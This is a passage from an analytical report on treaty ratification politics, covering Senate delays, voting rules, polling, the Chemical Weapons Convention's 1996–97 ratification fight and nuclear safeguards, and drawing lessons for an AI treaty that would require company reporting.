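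Kelley and Pevehouse's finding on implementing legislation is the most relevant to AI, since a duty to report company data would probably need new laws. Treaties that required such legislation waited about 40 percent longer for the Senate's consent, though this estimate only just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance. Kelley and Pevehouse convert the 40 percent into six extra years, but that figure is for a human rights treaty, the slowest kind. For a treaty with the average wait of two years, the increase is about ten months.

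The published coefficients imply that the delay also grows with the share of seats in Congress held by the president's party, starting from zero at about 37 percent. A president with large majorities might therefore struggle to interest the Senate in an AI treaty that needed its own legislation, unless the party already considered AI a priority.

Lack of time may not be the whole explanation. Treaties that require new laws usually require a country to change more than other treaties do, and senators may be objecting to the change itself. Kelley and Pevehouse control for a treaty's subject but not for how much change it requires, so their result cannot separate the effect of limited time from that of objections to the change.

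### Voting rules and political checks

Comparing voting rules requires data from more than one country. In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2011) studied 2,595 bilateral investment treaties that 176 states signed between 1959 and 2007. These treaties protect companies that invest abroad. By the end of that period 2,030 were in force, and more than 90 percent of those had taken effect within five years of signature. Ratification rates differed widely between countries. Hungary and its partners had ratified 56 of its 58 treaties, while Brazil had signed 14 and ratified none.

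Haftel and Thompson scored each country's approval procedure from zero, where no legislative vote is necessary, to three, where the treaty needs a supermajority, as in the United States. They gave each treaty the higher of the two countries' scores, because both countries have to ratify it. A pending treaty with a score one standard deviation above the average was more than 25 percent less likely to enter into force in a given month than one with an average score.

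They also measured the party in power and broader checks on the executive, such as courts, regional governments and opposition parties. The table gives their predictions for the share of treaties in force within five years. The rows come from different statistical models, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Feature | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Formal approval | No legislative vote: almost all | Majorities in two houses: about half |
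| Checks on the executive | Weak: about 50 percent | Strong: about 25 percent |
| Party in power | Left-wing government in at least one country: about 90 percent | In neither country: about 60 percent |

The first two rows support Putnam's claim that harder approval procedures leave fewer agreements that can pass. The third row is more surprising. Haftel and Thompson suggest that workers may gain most from foreign investment, or that a left-wing government's signature reassures sceptics because such governments are usually wary of foreign capital. The second explanation resembles the advantage that hawks have in arms control.

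Pairs of countries also ratified faster if they were formal allies or voted alike in the UN General Assembly. The pairs that voted most alike were predicted to ratify within about 20 months, while pairs with less similar records would take about 40 months to reach the same rate. The United States and China are not formal allies and do not vote alike, so an AI treaty that included both would have neither advantage.

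A record of ratifying past treaties shortened the wait too, by about 12 percent for each standard deviation above the average. American officials told Haftel and Thompson that they hesitated to open talks with countries that might not follow through. Kelley and Pevehouse quote John Bellinger, a former State Department legal adviser, as saying that the United States' own negotiating partners had no confidence that the executive branch could get a controversial treaty through the Senate. If a country repeatedly fails to ratify treaties, its partners may stop making concessions.

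Industry opposition can matter more than the formal rule. The US Senate quickly approved a 1992 investment treaty with Russia, but the Russian parliament did not approve it, partly because the oil lobby opposed letting in foreign ventures. Russia had still not ratified the treaty almost twenty years later. A State Department official said that no one could have anticipated the parliament's "unspecified concerns".

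Investment treaties have very similar terms, which makes them useful for comparing countries but means they cannot show whether legislatures take longer over a treaty that requires more information. Haftel and Thompson expected treaties to take longer to ratify if they require larger changes or affect organised interests, but they left this for others to test. They also warned that multilateral treaties raise other problems, because a government may sign one to get the credit while counting on other states to prevent it from entering into force, or may delay ratification to bargain for better terms.

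### Ideology and party

In the American studies, conservative senators consistently resist treaties. Kelley and Pevehouse cite a 2003 study by David Auerswald and Forrest Maltzman, which found that conservatives were more likely to add reservations to treaties. In Kelley and Pevehouse's own data, the wait for consent was nearly 40 percent longer when the Foreign Relations Committee chair was one standard deviation more conservative. Presidents also took longer to submit treaties when the chair, or the most conservative member of the Senate, was further to the right.

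The chair's influence makes sense, because the committee can hold a treaty back. It suggests that supporters of an AI treaty should seek the chair's endorsement early, even if they already have 67 votes. The finding on reservations is harder to interpret, because a senator may add them either to weaken a treaty or to make it one she can vote for.

*President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* (Peake, Krutz and Hughes, 2012) concluded that polarisation, including conservatives' tendency to oppose significant treaties, also influenced Obama's decisions about when to use a treaty for major diplomacy. The study compared Obama with other presidents, using regressions on how often presidents used treaties and how long the Senate delayed them. Kelley and Pevehouse doubt that presidents choose so freely. They argue that officials usually settle an agreement's legal form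 when negotiations begin, largely by following past practice for the subject. Because there is little past practice for AI, a president would have more freedom to choose the form of an AI agreement, and critics would have more room to object to that choice.

### Security and weapons treaties

Security treaties might follow a different pattern, because a state that joins one can put itself at a military disadvantage. Karlas (2023), in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, examined three treaties that ban or regulate weapons such as landmines and cluster munitions. Of the 197 states that could have joined each treaty, 164 were parties to the 1997 mine ban, 125 to the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, and 110 to the 2008 cluster munitions convention.

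Karlas argues that democracies, and states in regions where many others have ratified, are more likely to join, while states in dangerous regions stay out or wait. How much each factor matters depends on how much the treaty could reduce a state's security. He tested the argument with a survival analysis of all three treaties. His argument fits Coe and Vaynman's view that states resist arms control when it could expose them to an adversary, although Karlas considered the security states lose by giving up weapons as well as by being monitored.

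The mine ban and the cluster munitions convention both require annual reports to the United Nations on stockpiles and contaminated land. The mine ban still has the most members of the three, so a reporting duty does not seem to have deterred most governments. But the United States, Russia and China stayed outside it. For an AI treaty, having the states with the most to report as members would matter more than the total number of parties.

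### Testing information duties directly

None of these studies isolates the effect of an information duty. *Advice but no Consent*, Frazier's dissertation on how the US Senate has dealt with human rights treaties, comes closer. Frazier classified the treaties by the rights they contain and by their procedures, which included international oversight, dispute settlement and requirements for domestic implementation. US ratification correlated with the rights but not with the procedures. Treaties that emphasised women's rights or positive rights (entitlements to something, such as education, rather than protection from interference) were significantly less likely to succeed.

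Senators still spent much of their time debating procedures. Those who criticised the procedures tended to do so when the treaty also emphasised rights that the Senate resisted. Frazier also found that the Senate was willing to use conditions to deal with procedures it disliked, but not to rescue treaties on women's rights or positive rights. If senators treated AI in the same way, some objections to foreign inspectors would really be objections to regulating AI at all, and negotiators would gain few votes by weakening the inspections.

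This evidence is useful but has limited bearing on AI. Human rights committees mostly examine how a government treats people, and they seldom ask for a company's trade secrets. There are also few human rights treaties, so the analysis could miss a moderate effect. Frazier's result on implementation requirements differs from Kelley and Pevehouse's finding that treaties needing new laws took longer to ratify. Both results can be true if such requirements delay ratification without determining whether it eventually happens.

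Many arms control treaties require declarations or inspections, so their progress is another rough check on whether information duties delay consent. In Kelley and Pevehouse's models, multilateral arms control treaties did not take significantly longer to receive consent than environmental ones. They probably would have if information duties alone caused long delays. However, environmental treaties often require reports too, so the comparison is mainly between heavier and lighter duties.

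Carnegie and Carson recount that in 1978 the United States had clear evidence that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but kept the evidence to itself. Their paper *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) tests whether governments share more of this kind of intelligence when the IAEA can keep it confidential. They collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation. As the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

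The increase in sharing directly supports the theory. The fall in suspected facilities supports it less directly, because governments can abandon nuclear programmes for many reasons. Neither result shows how legislators behave, since officials usually decide whether to share intelligence without asking a legislature. But the study shows that governments respond to an agency's confidentiality rules. Supporters of an AI treaty could therefore reasonably tell legislators that good rules would bring in more information, but they would need other evidence that such rules win votes for ratification.

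### Treaties that never reach a vote

Recorded votes overstate how willing legislatures are to approve treaties. Presidents rarely submit a treaty that they expect the Senate to reject, and Senate leaders rarely schedule a vote on one. *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification* (Jeong 2020) counts only seven treaties that the Senate has rejected since the Treaty of Versailles in 1920. The Senate approved many others almost unanimously.

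Suppose a country signs 100 treaties and its legislature would reject 30 of them. If the government holds back 28 of those 30, the record will show 70 approvals and two defeats. Someone who looked only at the votes would estimate the risk of rejection at about 3 percent, when it was 30 percent.

Executive agreements remove still more cases from the record. *U.S. Treaty-Making By the Numbers* (2006), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, reproduces State Department figures for 1986 to 2004. They add up to 5,760 international agreements that the United States concluded and 335 treaties that the Senate consented to, or about 6 percent as many. The yearly percentage ranged from 0.7 in 1987 to 20.7 in 1998. The Senate approved only 19 treaties during the Obama administration, according to *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, a study of treaties and executive agreements.

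Presidents also hold treaties back when they expect opposition in the Senate. In 1995 Bill Clinton wanted to submit the UN convention on children's rights to the Senate. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, introduced a resolution with 26 co-sponsors urging him not to. The United States has not ratified the convention, and the Senate has never voted on it, so the opposition does not appear in vote counts.

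The distortion probably makes treaties with intrusive information duties look easier to approve than they are. If governments submit a treaty with strong inspections only when they are confident of support, the inspection treaties that reach a vote will tend to pass. Negotiators can also remove a controversial duty before signature. This may partly explain why Frazier found no link between oversight and ratification, since negotiators had already accepted the oversight provisions in those treaties.

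Both duration studies tried to correct for selection. Haftel and Thompson modeled signature and entry into force together. Kelley and Pevehouse added each treaty's predicted chance of submission to their model of the Senate stage. The results changed little in either study. These checks address selection between one stage and the next, but they cannot account for provisions that negotiators dropped or treaties that nobody proposed.

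Governments sometimes misjudge a legislature. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61–38 for the UN convention on disability rights, short of the two-thirds it needed, although the committee's chairman had expected it to pass quickly. The timing of a vote can also help. Obama scheduled the New START vote for the weeks after the 2010 midterm elections. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019), an article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, credits the delay with giving a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support the treaty.

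### Experiments on hawks and doves

Survey experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides what each respondent reads. Mattes and Weeks used one in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) to test whether hawkish presidents can make peace more easily. They randomly varied a president's reputation and asked Americans to judge how he dealt with a foreign rival. Respondents reacted more favourably to a peaceful gesture when a hawk made it. This supports an assumption behind the ratification premium, which *Ratification Premium* by Kreps and colleagues describes as the extra concessions doves must make to win approval. However, the respondents were members of the public, not senators.

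A hawkish leader may be less convincing to the other side. In two further experiments in 2021, American adults read about a hypothetical 2027 dispute with Russia in the Arctic. The Russian leader had a reputation for favouring either military or diplomatic solutions, and he closed either one of his Arctic bases or most of them. Respondents said whether the US president should reduce the number of American bases in response.

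The first of these experiments had 2,389 respondents and made Russia the stronger power in the Arctic. Few respondents wanted to reciprocate unless Russia closed so many bases that the local balance of power reversed, and a dovish Russian leader won more support than a hawkish one only in that case. The second had 2,186 respondents and made the United States stronger, and the dove won more support whether he closed one base or most of them. Respondents generally considered the hawk less sincere, and larger concessions did not eliminate this difference.

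A hawkish American president might therefore reassure senators about an AI treaty while making Chinese or Russian audiences more suspicious. The first experiment also suggests that Americans would be reluctant to accept restraint if they believed their country was behind in AI. But these scenarios involved unilateral withdrawals, which either leader could later reverse, and nobody had to hand over information. An experiment on an AI treaty would need to vary the reporting duty as well as the leader.

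### What polls on treaties measure

Broad public support for a treaty can have little effect on the outcome. Jeong combined three national polls on New START from November and December 2010, with 2,809 responses, to estimate support in each state. Jeong first estimated how support varied with respondents' age, sex, race and education and with features of their state, then used census data to weight the results to each state's population. Estimated support ranged from about 57 percent in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80 percent in Hawaii and Connecticut.

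Twenty-six senators voted against the treaty, although these estimates suggest that most people in each of their states supported it. Jeong found that a senator's general ideology predicted the vote well, and that adding state opinion on the treaty did not significantly improve the prediction. State opinion did predict votes when he left ideology out, because states where support for the treaty was stronger had elected more liberal senators. The same pattern appeared in the 1999 vote on the nuclear test ban, although Jeong had only one poll for that case.

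Jeong concludes that voters influence treaty votes indirectly, by electing senators who share their views. This is plausible, but it suggests that supporters of a particular treaty can gain little by persuading the public. A campaign that raised support in Oklahoma from 57 to 65 percent would not change the ideology of the state's senators, at least until the next election.

Republican voters did not simply follow their leaders either. Support for New START among Republicans fell from 59 percent in mid-November 2010 to 50 percent in December, after Senator Jon Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish with the treaty that year. Jeong found, however, that the drop was not statistically significant.

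Public support had so little effect partly because, as Jeong notes, arms control is not a salient issue for the public. Senators could expect few voters to punish them for opposing New START. A State Department treaty official told Kelley and Pevehouse that "treaties don't have a constituency." Kelley and Pevehouse give the example of the International Criminal Court. As many as 70 percent of Americans supported it in 2012, but opposition in the Senate held firm.

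When people know little about a treaty, their answers to a poll depend heavily on how the question is worded. CNN, whose polls Jeong used, told respondents that the presidents of the United States and Russia had signed a treaty "to reduce the number of nuclear weapons of each country", and asked whether the Senate should vote for it. The question did not mention that Russian inspectors would visit American bases, or that the two governments would exchange data on their missiles. The answers show that most people liked the idea of fewer nuclear weapons, but they show much less about whether people accepted the treaty's duty to share information.

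Polls about an AI treaty can have the same problem. A question about international cooperation to make AI safe mentions only the benefit, and many people would agree with it without thinking about who would receive what information. A better poll would randomly assign respondents to three groups. The first would read that countries had agreed to limit dangerous AI. The second would also read that American companies must report their largest training runs to an international agency, and the third that the agency's staff would include Chinese nationals. The difference in support between the groups would measure the public's view of D, the cost of disclosure.

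Such a poll might still not help much in predicting the eventual vote. An AI reporting duty would not directly burden most of the public, while the companies that had to report would know exactly what it required and could explain their objections to senators in detail. Broad support would help a treaty's advocates more if it came from voters who cared enough about AI to notice how their senators voted.

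## The chemical weapons treaty in the US Senate

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for an AI reporting duty. It bans poison gas and, to check that nobody makes it in secret, requires chemical companies to declare some of their activities and open their plants to international inspectors. Senators rarely have to decide whether to allow such inspections of private companies. President Bill Clinton's administration was about to lose the Senate vote in September 1996, so it withdrew the treaty. Seven months later the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions.

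### What the convention requires of industry

Many chemicals that can go into weapons also have ordinary uses, so the convention sorts them into three lists, called schedules. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996), Schedule 1 covers past weapons and chemicals with little civilian use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry typically makes in small quantities, and Schedule 3 covers less risky ones that it makes in bulk. Phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, is on Schedule 3. A government has to declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year.

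Companies report to their own government, which passes the declarations to the OPCW. OPCW inspectors then make routine visits to check them. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory, and the host may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope.

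A separate annex, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, protects what companies and governments reveal. It limits the agency to the minimum information it needs for its work. According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the host of an inspection may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection, but it must still show that it is complying with the treaty. The agency has to classify the information it receives by sensitivity. Under guidance from the OPCW (2008), sensitivity depends on how much damage disclosure could do, including to a commercial firm, and how much advantage it could give someone else.

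These rules can leave outsiders with little basis for judging whether the treaty works. In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in early 1998, the arms control analyst Amy Smithson pointed out that governments could require the agency to keep everything in their declarations and inspections secret. Some members were doing so to hide weapons programmes they had long denied.

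### The abandoned vote of 1996

The United States signed the convention in January 1993, in the last days of George H. W. Bush's presidency, and Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. Republicans won control of the Senate a year later, and Jesse Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Joseph Biden, his Democratic counterpart, could not recall Helms ever voting for an arms control agreement on the floor. The committee still recommended approval in the spring of 1996, with 7 conditions and 11 declarations of the Senate's views.

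The Los Angeles Times' *Senate OK of Chemical Weapons Pact Not Assured* reports that people in Washington had regarded approval as nearly certain. By the week of the scheduled vote in September, however, conservative lobbying had raised the number of declared opponents to about 25 of the 34 needed to block the treaty, and others were leaning against it. Then Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president and until recently the party's leader in the Senate, wrote to Republican senators that he had serious problems with the treaty. Opposition grew quickly after the letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Shelves Vote on Chemical Arms*, and the next day Clinton asked the Senate to postpone the vote.

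Dole's letter shows the effect of a trusted endorser opposing a treaty. It also came less than two months before the election in which he was running against Clinton, so senators could not easily tell whether he was judging the treaty or campaigning.

### The opponents' case and the replies

Helms made the argument about espionage most vividly. He warned in the Congressional Record (1997), the official transcript of debates, that inspectors from China and Iran would go through companies' confidential papers, question employees and take away samples "whenever they want to". Senator Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, wanted the United States to refuse all inspectors from states that sponsored terrorism. The Eagle Forum (1997), a conservative campaign group, also warned that companies would lose secrets. But better confidentiality rules would not have won over opponents like the Eagle Forum,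 which also listed the treaty with global taxes and international gun control as threats to American sovereignty.

Richard Lugar, the Indiana Republican who led the case for the treaty in his party, replied that inspectors would see much less than Helms feared. According to the Congressional Record, companies could cover equipment, remove papers, and limit how many inspectors entered an area and for how long. Employees did not have to answer questions unrelated to chemical weapons. The government could also reject individual inspectors each year when the agency proposed its list. Lugar called the risk to trade secrets limited. Some risk remained, because a trained chemist can learn something from the size and layout of a plant even when covers hide the controls.

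The constitutional objection concerned the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and requires "probable cause" for a warrant. Helms complained that foreign inspectors would have powers that American police lacked. Routine inspections were easier to reconcile with the amendment. The Supreme Court had held in 1978 that federal workplace inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses them entry, but can get one by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan. A challenge inspection is harder to justify to a judge, because it may rest on another country's suspicion and on intelligence that country will not share. If the judge refused a warrant, the United States might be unable to admit the inspectors. The convention's negotiators had foreseen this, and its rules on access to a challenged site allow for a host's constitutional obligations on searches and property.

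John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, raised a different constitutional problem in 1998. He argued that inspectors would exercise government power on American soil without being appointed in the way the Constitution requires for federal officers. Supporters of international inspection can answer that the inspectors cannot force their way in, since American officials obtain and enforce the warrant. Supporters of an AI treaty could give the same answer only if national officials kept control of entry.

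Opponents also doubted that the treaty would detect cheating. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Spring, 1996), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quoted James Woolsey, a former director of central intelligence, who had told the committee that he could not claim high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones. North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iraq had not signed. Lugar conceded that a determined country could probably hide a small programme, but argued that what mattered was a stockpile large enough to affect a war. He cited Pentagon studies that put the amount needed to seriously disrupt American logistics at several hundred to a thousand tons. Woolsey supported the treaty despite his doubts about detection. In a statement quoted in the Congressional Record, he and two other specialists, Ronald Lehman and David Kay, described its verification tools as stronger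 than those of other arms control treaties.

Later events support both sides. Before the convention took effect, only Russia and the United States admitted having chemical weapons. Smithson reported that within months India had declared an arsenal, China and France had declared production facilities, and another country had declared a stockpile in confidence. Declarations therefore revealed programmes that governments had denied. But around 30 of the first 100 or so members had not filed their initial declarations, and some of those that did left things out. OPCW investigators also concluded that Syria's air force used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined in 2013.

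### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

Spring estimated that the convention could affect more than 7,700 American facilities and directly cost business up to $200 million a year, or about $26,000 per facility, with indirect costs in the billions. But the companies that would bear much of this cost wanted the treaty. In a letter quoted in the Congressional Record, 53 chief executives of large chemical companies warned that failure to ratify would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright put the loss at $600 million a year.

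American chemical exporters expected to lose sales if the Senate rejected the convention, because it restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that do not join. American negotiators had pressed for these restrictions to put pressure on hostile states. By late 1996 enough countries had ratified for the convention to take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States, so senators could no longer preserve the status quo by voting no. In Putnam's terms, the trade restrictions had enlarged the American win-set by making rejection worse for the United States.

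The industry also knew what it was agreeing to. Most of the affected companies had played a major part in the negotiations, according to the explanatory notes in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, expressed concern about reporting in September 1996, but then concluded that the rules would probably not cover its members and told Lugar that its concerns had been answered.

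Spring suspected that the industry's trade association was putting profit before security, and perhaps hoped to sell more chemicals to countries like Iran. He and the chief executives agreed that companies would face stricter export limits if the United States stayed out of the treaty. This commercial motive makes the industry an unreliable source on whether Iran would comply. But its support is better evidence than a general's about how much disclosure would harm companies, because companies that expected to lose valuable secrets would have had to weigh that loss against the extra sales.

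### The bargaining of 1997

The November 1996 elections gave the Republicans two more Senate seats, for a total of 55, so any improvement in the treaty's chances did not come from a friendlier Senate. In *Letter from Helms to Lott* (1997), Chairman Helms told Trent Lott, the majority leader, that he still opposed the treaty. Clinton and Lott agreed to negotiate. Documents in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) record 30 hours of talks between the White House and a group of nine senators chosen by Lott, then about 28 hours of talks between Biden and Helms.

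On 15 April Biden announced that the two sides had agreed on 23 conditions, and two days later there were 28. Of the five additions, one limited what the United States would pay the agency, and another protected the use of tear gas in some military operations. The other three concerned information from companies: confidential business information, chemical samples and search warrants. So the protections that mattered most to business were among the last the two sides settled.

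Helms still opposed the treaty but let it go to the floor. The next day, the administration announced that it would merge its arms control agency into the State Department, as he had long demanded. Many observers saw the merger as part of what he got in return. If so, it was a concession unrelated to chemical weapons or military strength.

### Conditions on information

The 28 conditions are almost as long as the treaty. Many dealt with money, reports to Congress, export controls or the Senate's own powers. One required the Pentagon to keep American forces well defended against chemical attack, which resembles the military side payments that Kreps and colleagues describe. Some, unlike the conditions on information, had no practical effect. Biden's notes on one of these, a finding about terrorism, said that "no harm is done" by including it.

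Condition 5 of the resolution adopted by the U.S. Senate (1997) restricted what American intelligence agencies could give the OPCW. Before they shared anything, the president had to certify that procedures were in place to protect sources and methods. Officials had to remove anything that could reveal a source, obtain approval from across the intelligence community, and determine that a leak would do no more than minimal damage. The director of central intelligence could waive these rules for a particular document if the country's vital interests required it. The president had to tell the intelligence committees about any leak within 15 days after the government learned of it. Carnegie and Carson found that governments share more intelligence with an agency that can protect it, and the Senate made protection a legal precondition for sharing.

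Condition 16 applied if an OPCW employee wilfully disclosed confidential business information without authority and an American company lost money as a result. The president then had to notify Congress, and the agency's director-general had 270 days to waive the employee's immunity from prosecution and lawsuits. If he did not, the United States would withhold half of its annual contribution until he did or until the company was satisfied. Since condition 22 capped the regular contribution at $25 million, the penalty would be at most about $12.5 million a year, before adjustment for inflation. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* notes that members lose their vote when their arrears exceed two years' dues, so the United States could have lost its own vote after about four years of half payments. The condition gave the agency a reason to discipline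 its staff, but it did not address leaks that nobody could trace.

To help prevent leaks, Condition 3 required the OPCW to have an independent oversight office that would audit its handling of confidential information every year. The penalty for noncompliance was again the loss of half the American contribution.

Condition 18 required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. The convention lets inspectors send samples to agency-approved laboratories abroad, so this condition limited what inspectors could do as well as protecting secrets. Condition 28 required American officials to obtain a warrant whenever an owner refused entry. A challenge inspection required a criminal warrant based on probable cause, and a routine inspection required an administrative warrant, which is easier to get.

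The convention forbids reservations to its articles. The Senate asserted its right to make them anyway, but instead of using it, set conditions that bound the president and left the text unchanged. Clinton made the certifications needed for ratification on 25 April, the day after the vote. The condition on samples still had much the same effect as a reservation, because it limited what inspectors could do in the United States. Banning reservations from an AI treaty therefore may not ensure that every member accepts the same duties.

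### The five conditions struck out

Helms and Lott had wanted 33 conditions, and the two sides could not agree on the last five. Under an agreed procedure, the resolution came to the floor with all 33. The Senate accepted the first 28 together, and supporters could then move to strike each of the other five but could not offer substitutes. Striking a condition took only a simple majority.

| Condition | What it would have required | Lugar's main objection |
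|---|---|---|
| 29 | Russia first ratifies, honours two earlier agreements and ends all chemical weapons activity | Russian hardliners would decide whether the United States joined |
| 30 | China, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran, Iraq and other named types of state ratify first | Hostile governments would have a veto |
| 31 | The United States refuses all inspectors from states that supported terrorism or broke US non-proliferation law | Other countries would refuse American inspectors |
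| 32 | Members first delete an article on defensive aid and amend one on chemical trade | Any one member could block the changes |
| 33 | The president first certifies high confidence in detecting one metric ton of illegal agent within a year | No president could ever certify this |

Lugar and others described four of these as "killer" conditions because the president could not meet them by 29 April, if ever. The other, Condition 31, would have allowed the United States to join, and was the only one about what foreigners might learn inside American companies. Lugar had preferred a milder version, under which the president would tell the intelligence committees each approved inspector's nationality and anything damaging that agencies knew about the inspector.

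The Senate struck out all five disputed conditions on 24 April. The outcome had been uncertain. A day earlier, the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) had judged that opinion was turning against the treaty. Four former Republican defence secretaries opposed it, while Colin Powell and other retired military leaders supported it. But Dole endorsed the treaty at the White House, and The Spokesman-Review reported that the 28 agreed conditions had persuaded him. Lott declared his support only on the day of the vote, after Clinton promised in writing to be prepared to withdraw if other countries used the articles on aid and trade to spread chemical weapons technology.

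All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favour, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997). The treaty needed 22 Republican votes. The conditions, the deadline, the end of the election campaign and the new endorsements all came between the two attempts, so nobody can say how many votes each one gained. By the time of the final promises, the two sides had settled nearly all their differences over the duty to give information. Lott's last worry was what Iran might receive from other members, not what inspectors might take from American companies.

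Public opinion seems to have mattered less. Helms cited a poll in which 84 percent of Americans supported a treaty to ban poison gas worldwide, and said he would probably have agreed if he had known nothing about the treaty before the Senate. The question, as he read it out, did not mention inspections.

Russia ratified in November 1997, and Iran joined the same month. Conditions 29 and 30 would have required the United States to wait for them before ratifying. Lugar had predicted that American ratification would put pressure on Moscow, and the timing supports his prediction, although Russia also wanted foreign money to help destroy its arsenal.

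### The implementing act and the power to refuse

Clinton ratified the treaty before Congress had passed the law needed to collect data from companies. The State Department normally waits for such a law, as it did with the Basel Convention, but waiting would have meant missing the 29 April deadline. Both houses passed versions of a bill in 1997, but the House attached an unrelated provision shortly before Congress adjourned, and the Senate did not vote on the House version. The United States was therefore in breach of a treaty it had pressed others to join, and companies willing to report had no rules for doing so.

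Congress finally passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* that October, as part of a large spending law. The act made it illegal to wilfully obstruct an authorised inspection. It also ruled out any reduction of constitutional rights and made the United States liable in its own courts for certain losses caused by inspectors, so that companies would not have to sue an international agency with legal immunity. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) were still a proposal in July 1999, more than two years after ratification.

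The act also lets the president refuse any inspection in the United States that "may pose a threat" to national security interests (U.S. Code, *National security exception*, 2019), a power the convention does not give. The United States has a similar right in its nuclear safeguards agreements, but its partners accepted that right in the text. Congress added the chemical weapons exception on its own, after other countries had ratified the convention on the understanding that challenge inspections could take place anywhere.

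Smithson, writing before the act passed, argued that this power directly contradicted the convention. She expected other countries to copy it and refuse American requests for inspections on the same grounds. She feared they would also copy the exemption for samples. Inspectors carry their own equipment and would seldom need an outside laboratory, but when they did, its analysis might be the only way to determine whether a country had cheated. She also thought the exemptions were unnecessary, because the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the original rules.

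Her argument is sound in principle, but there is little evidence on how much harm followed. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so no president had occasion to refuse one. The exemption may not have mattered, or governments may have seen little point in requesting inspections that others could now feel free to refuse. The exemption did not stop countries from joining the convention, which has 193 members. For supporters of an AI treaty, the act is a warning that a legislature may accept inspections when it approves the treaty and then weaken them in a later vote.

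### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one, borrowing from the chemical treaty. As in the chemical treaty, the draft article on confidentiality limited the new organisation to the information it needed and the least intrusive methods. By the spring of 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had circulated a complete text. Under it, governments would declare biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some production plants. The organisation's staff would visit a random selection of these sites, and members could request an investigation of a suspected violation.

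On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text and that further changes would not make it acceptable. The administration of George W. Bush believed that the protocol would do little to expose cheating and would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. That December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the Senate never had a text to consider.

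American drug companies had opposed routine visits throughout the talks. Their trade association, PhRMA, would accept investigations where there was evidence of a violation, but not visits to sites that nobody suspected. Drug companies already admitted inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration, so they were worried about who would receive the information rather than about inspection itself.

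Drug companies also had more to lose than chemical companies and less to gain. A visitor could take a few cells of a production strain, which can multiply and may give a competitor much of what it needs, whereas a visitor to a phosgene plant could take nothing comparable. The protocol had no trade restrictions like those that made chemical exporters fear being left out of their treaty, and drug companies had not spent years helping to write it, as chemical companies had with theirs.

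The industry's opposition was probably not decisive by itself. The administration separately wanted to protect biodefence research and doubted that any inspection could distinguish a weapons programme from legitimate work with the same equipment. European governments with large drug industries, including Britain and Germany, were prepared to accept the text.

AI companies could be in either position. A report of how much computing hardware a company operates, like a declaration of how much phosgene a plant makes, would reveal little that a competitor could copy. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are more like a production strain, because someone who obtains them has most of the product. Companies would therefore have the drug industry's reasons to resist any inspection that could expose the weights. They would have the chemical industry's reasons to support a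 treaty only if staying outside it would lose them customers.

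## Nuclear safeguards and the test ban

The company secrets that worried American drug makers matter less in nuclear safeguards, because governments own or closely regulate most of what inspectors want to see. Disputes more often concern national security and fairness between states. In 1997 the IAEA asked governments to accept the Additional Protocol, which requires them to give the agency more information. Most have accepted it, though the United States took more than ten years. Several governments have refused even to negotiate. Iran signed the protocol, but its parliament has repeatedly voted to restrict inspections.

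### What the Additional Protocol requires

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Under the standard 1971 agreement, a government reports how much material it has and where, and inspectors check the figures on site. For twenty years the agency mostly checked whether these declarations were correct, not whether they were complete. VERTIC's *Is the Additional Protocol ‘Optional’?* (2011), by Australia's former safeguards chief John Carlson, explains that this was because experts expected any secret programme to divert declared material or misuse declared facilities, so the accounts would expose it.

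*The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hibbs, 2012) describes how inspectors could visit only certain places at Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium by three methods, in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites closed to inspectors. North Korean staff had separated plutonium at a centre that inspectors did visit, but only while the inspectors were away.

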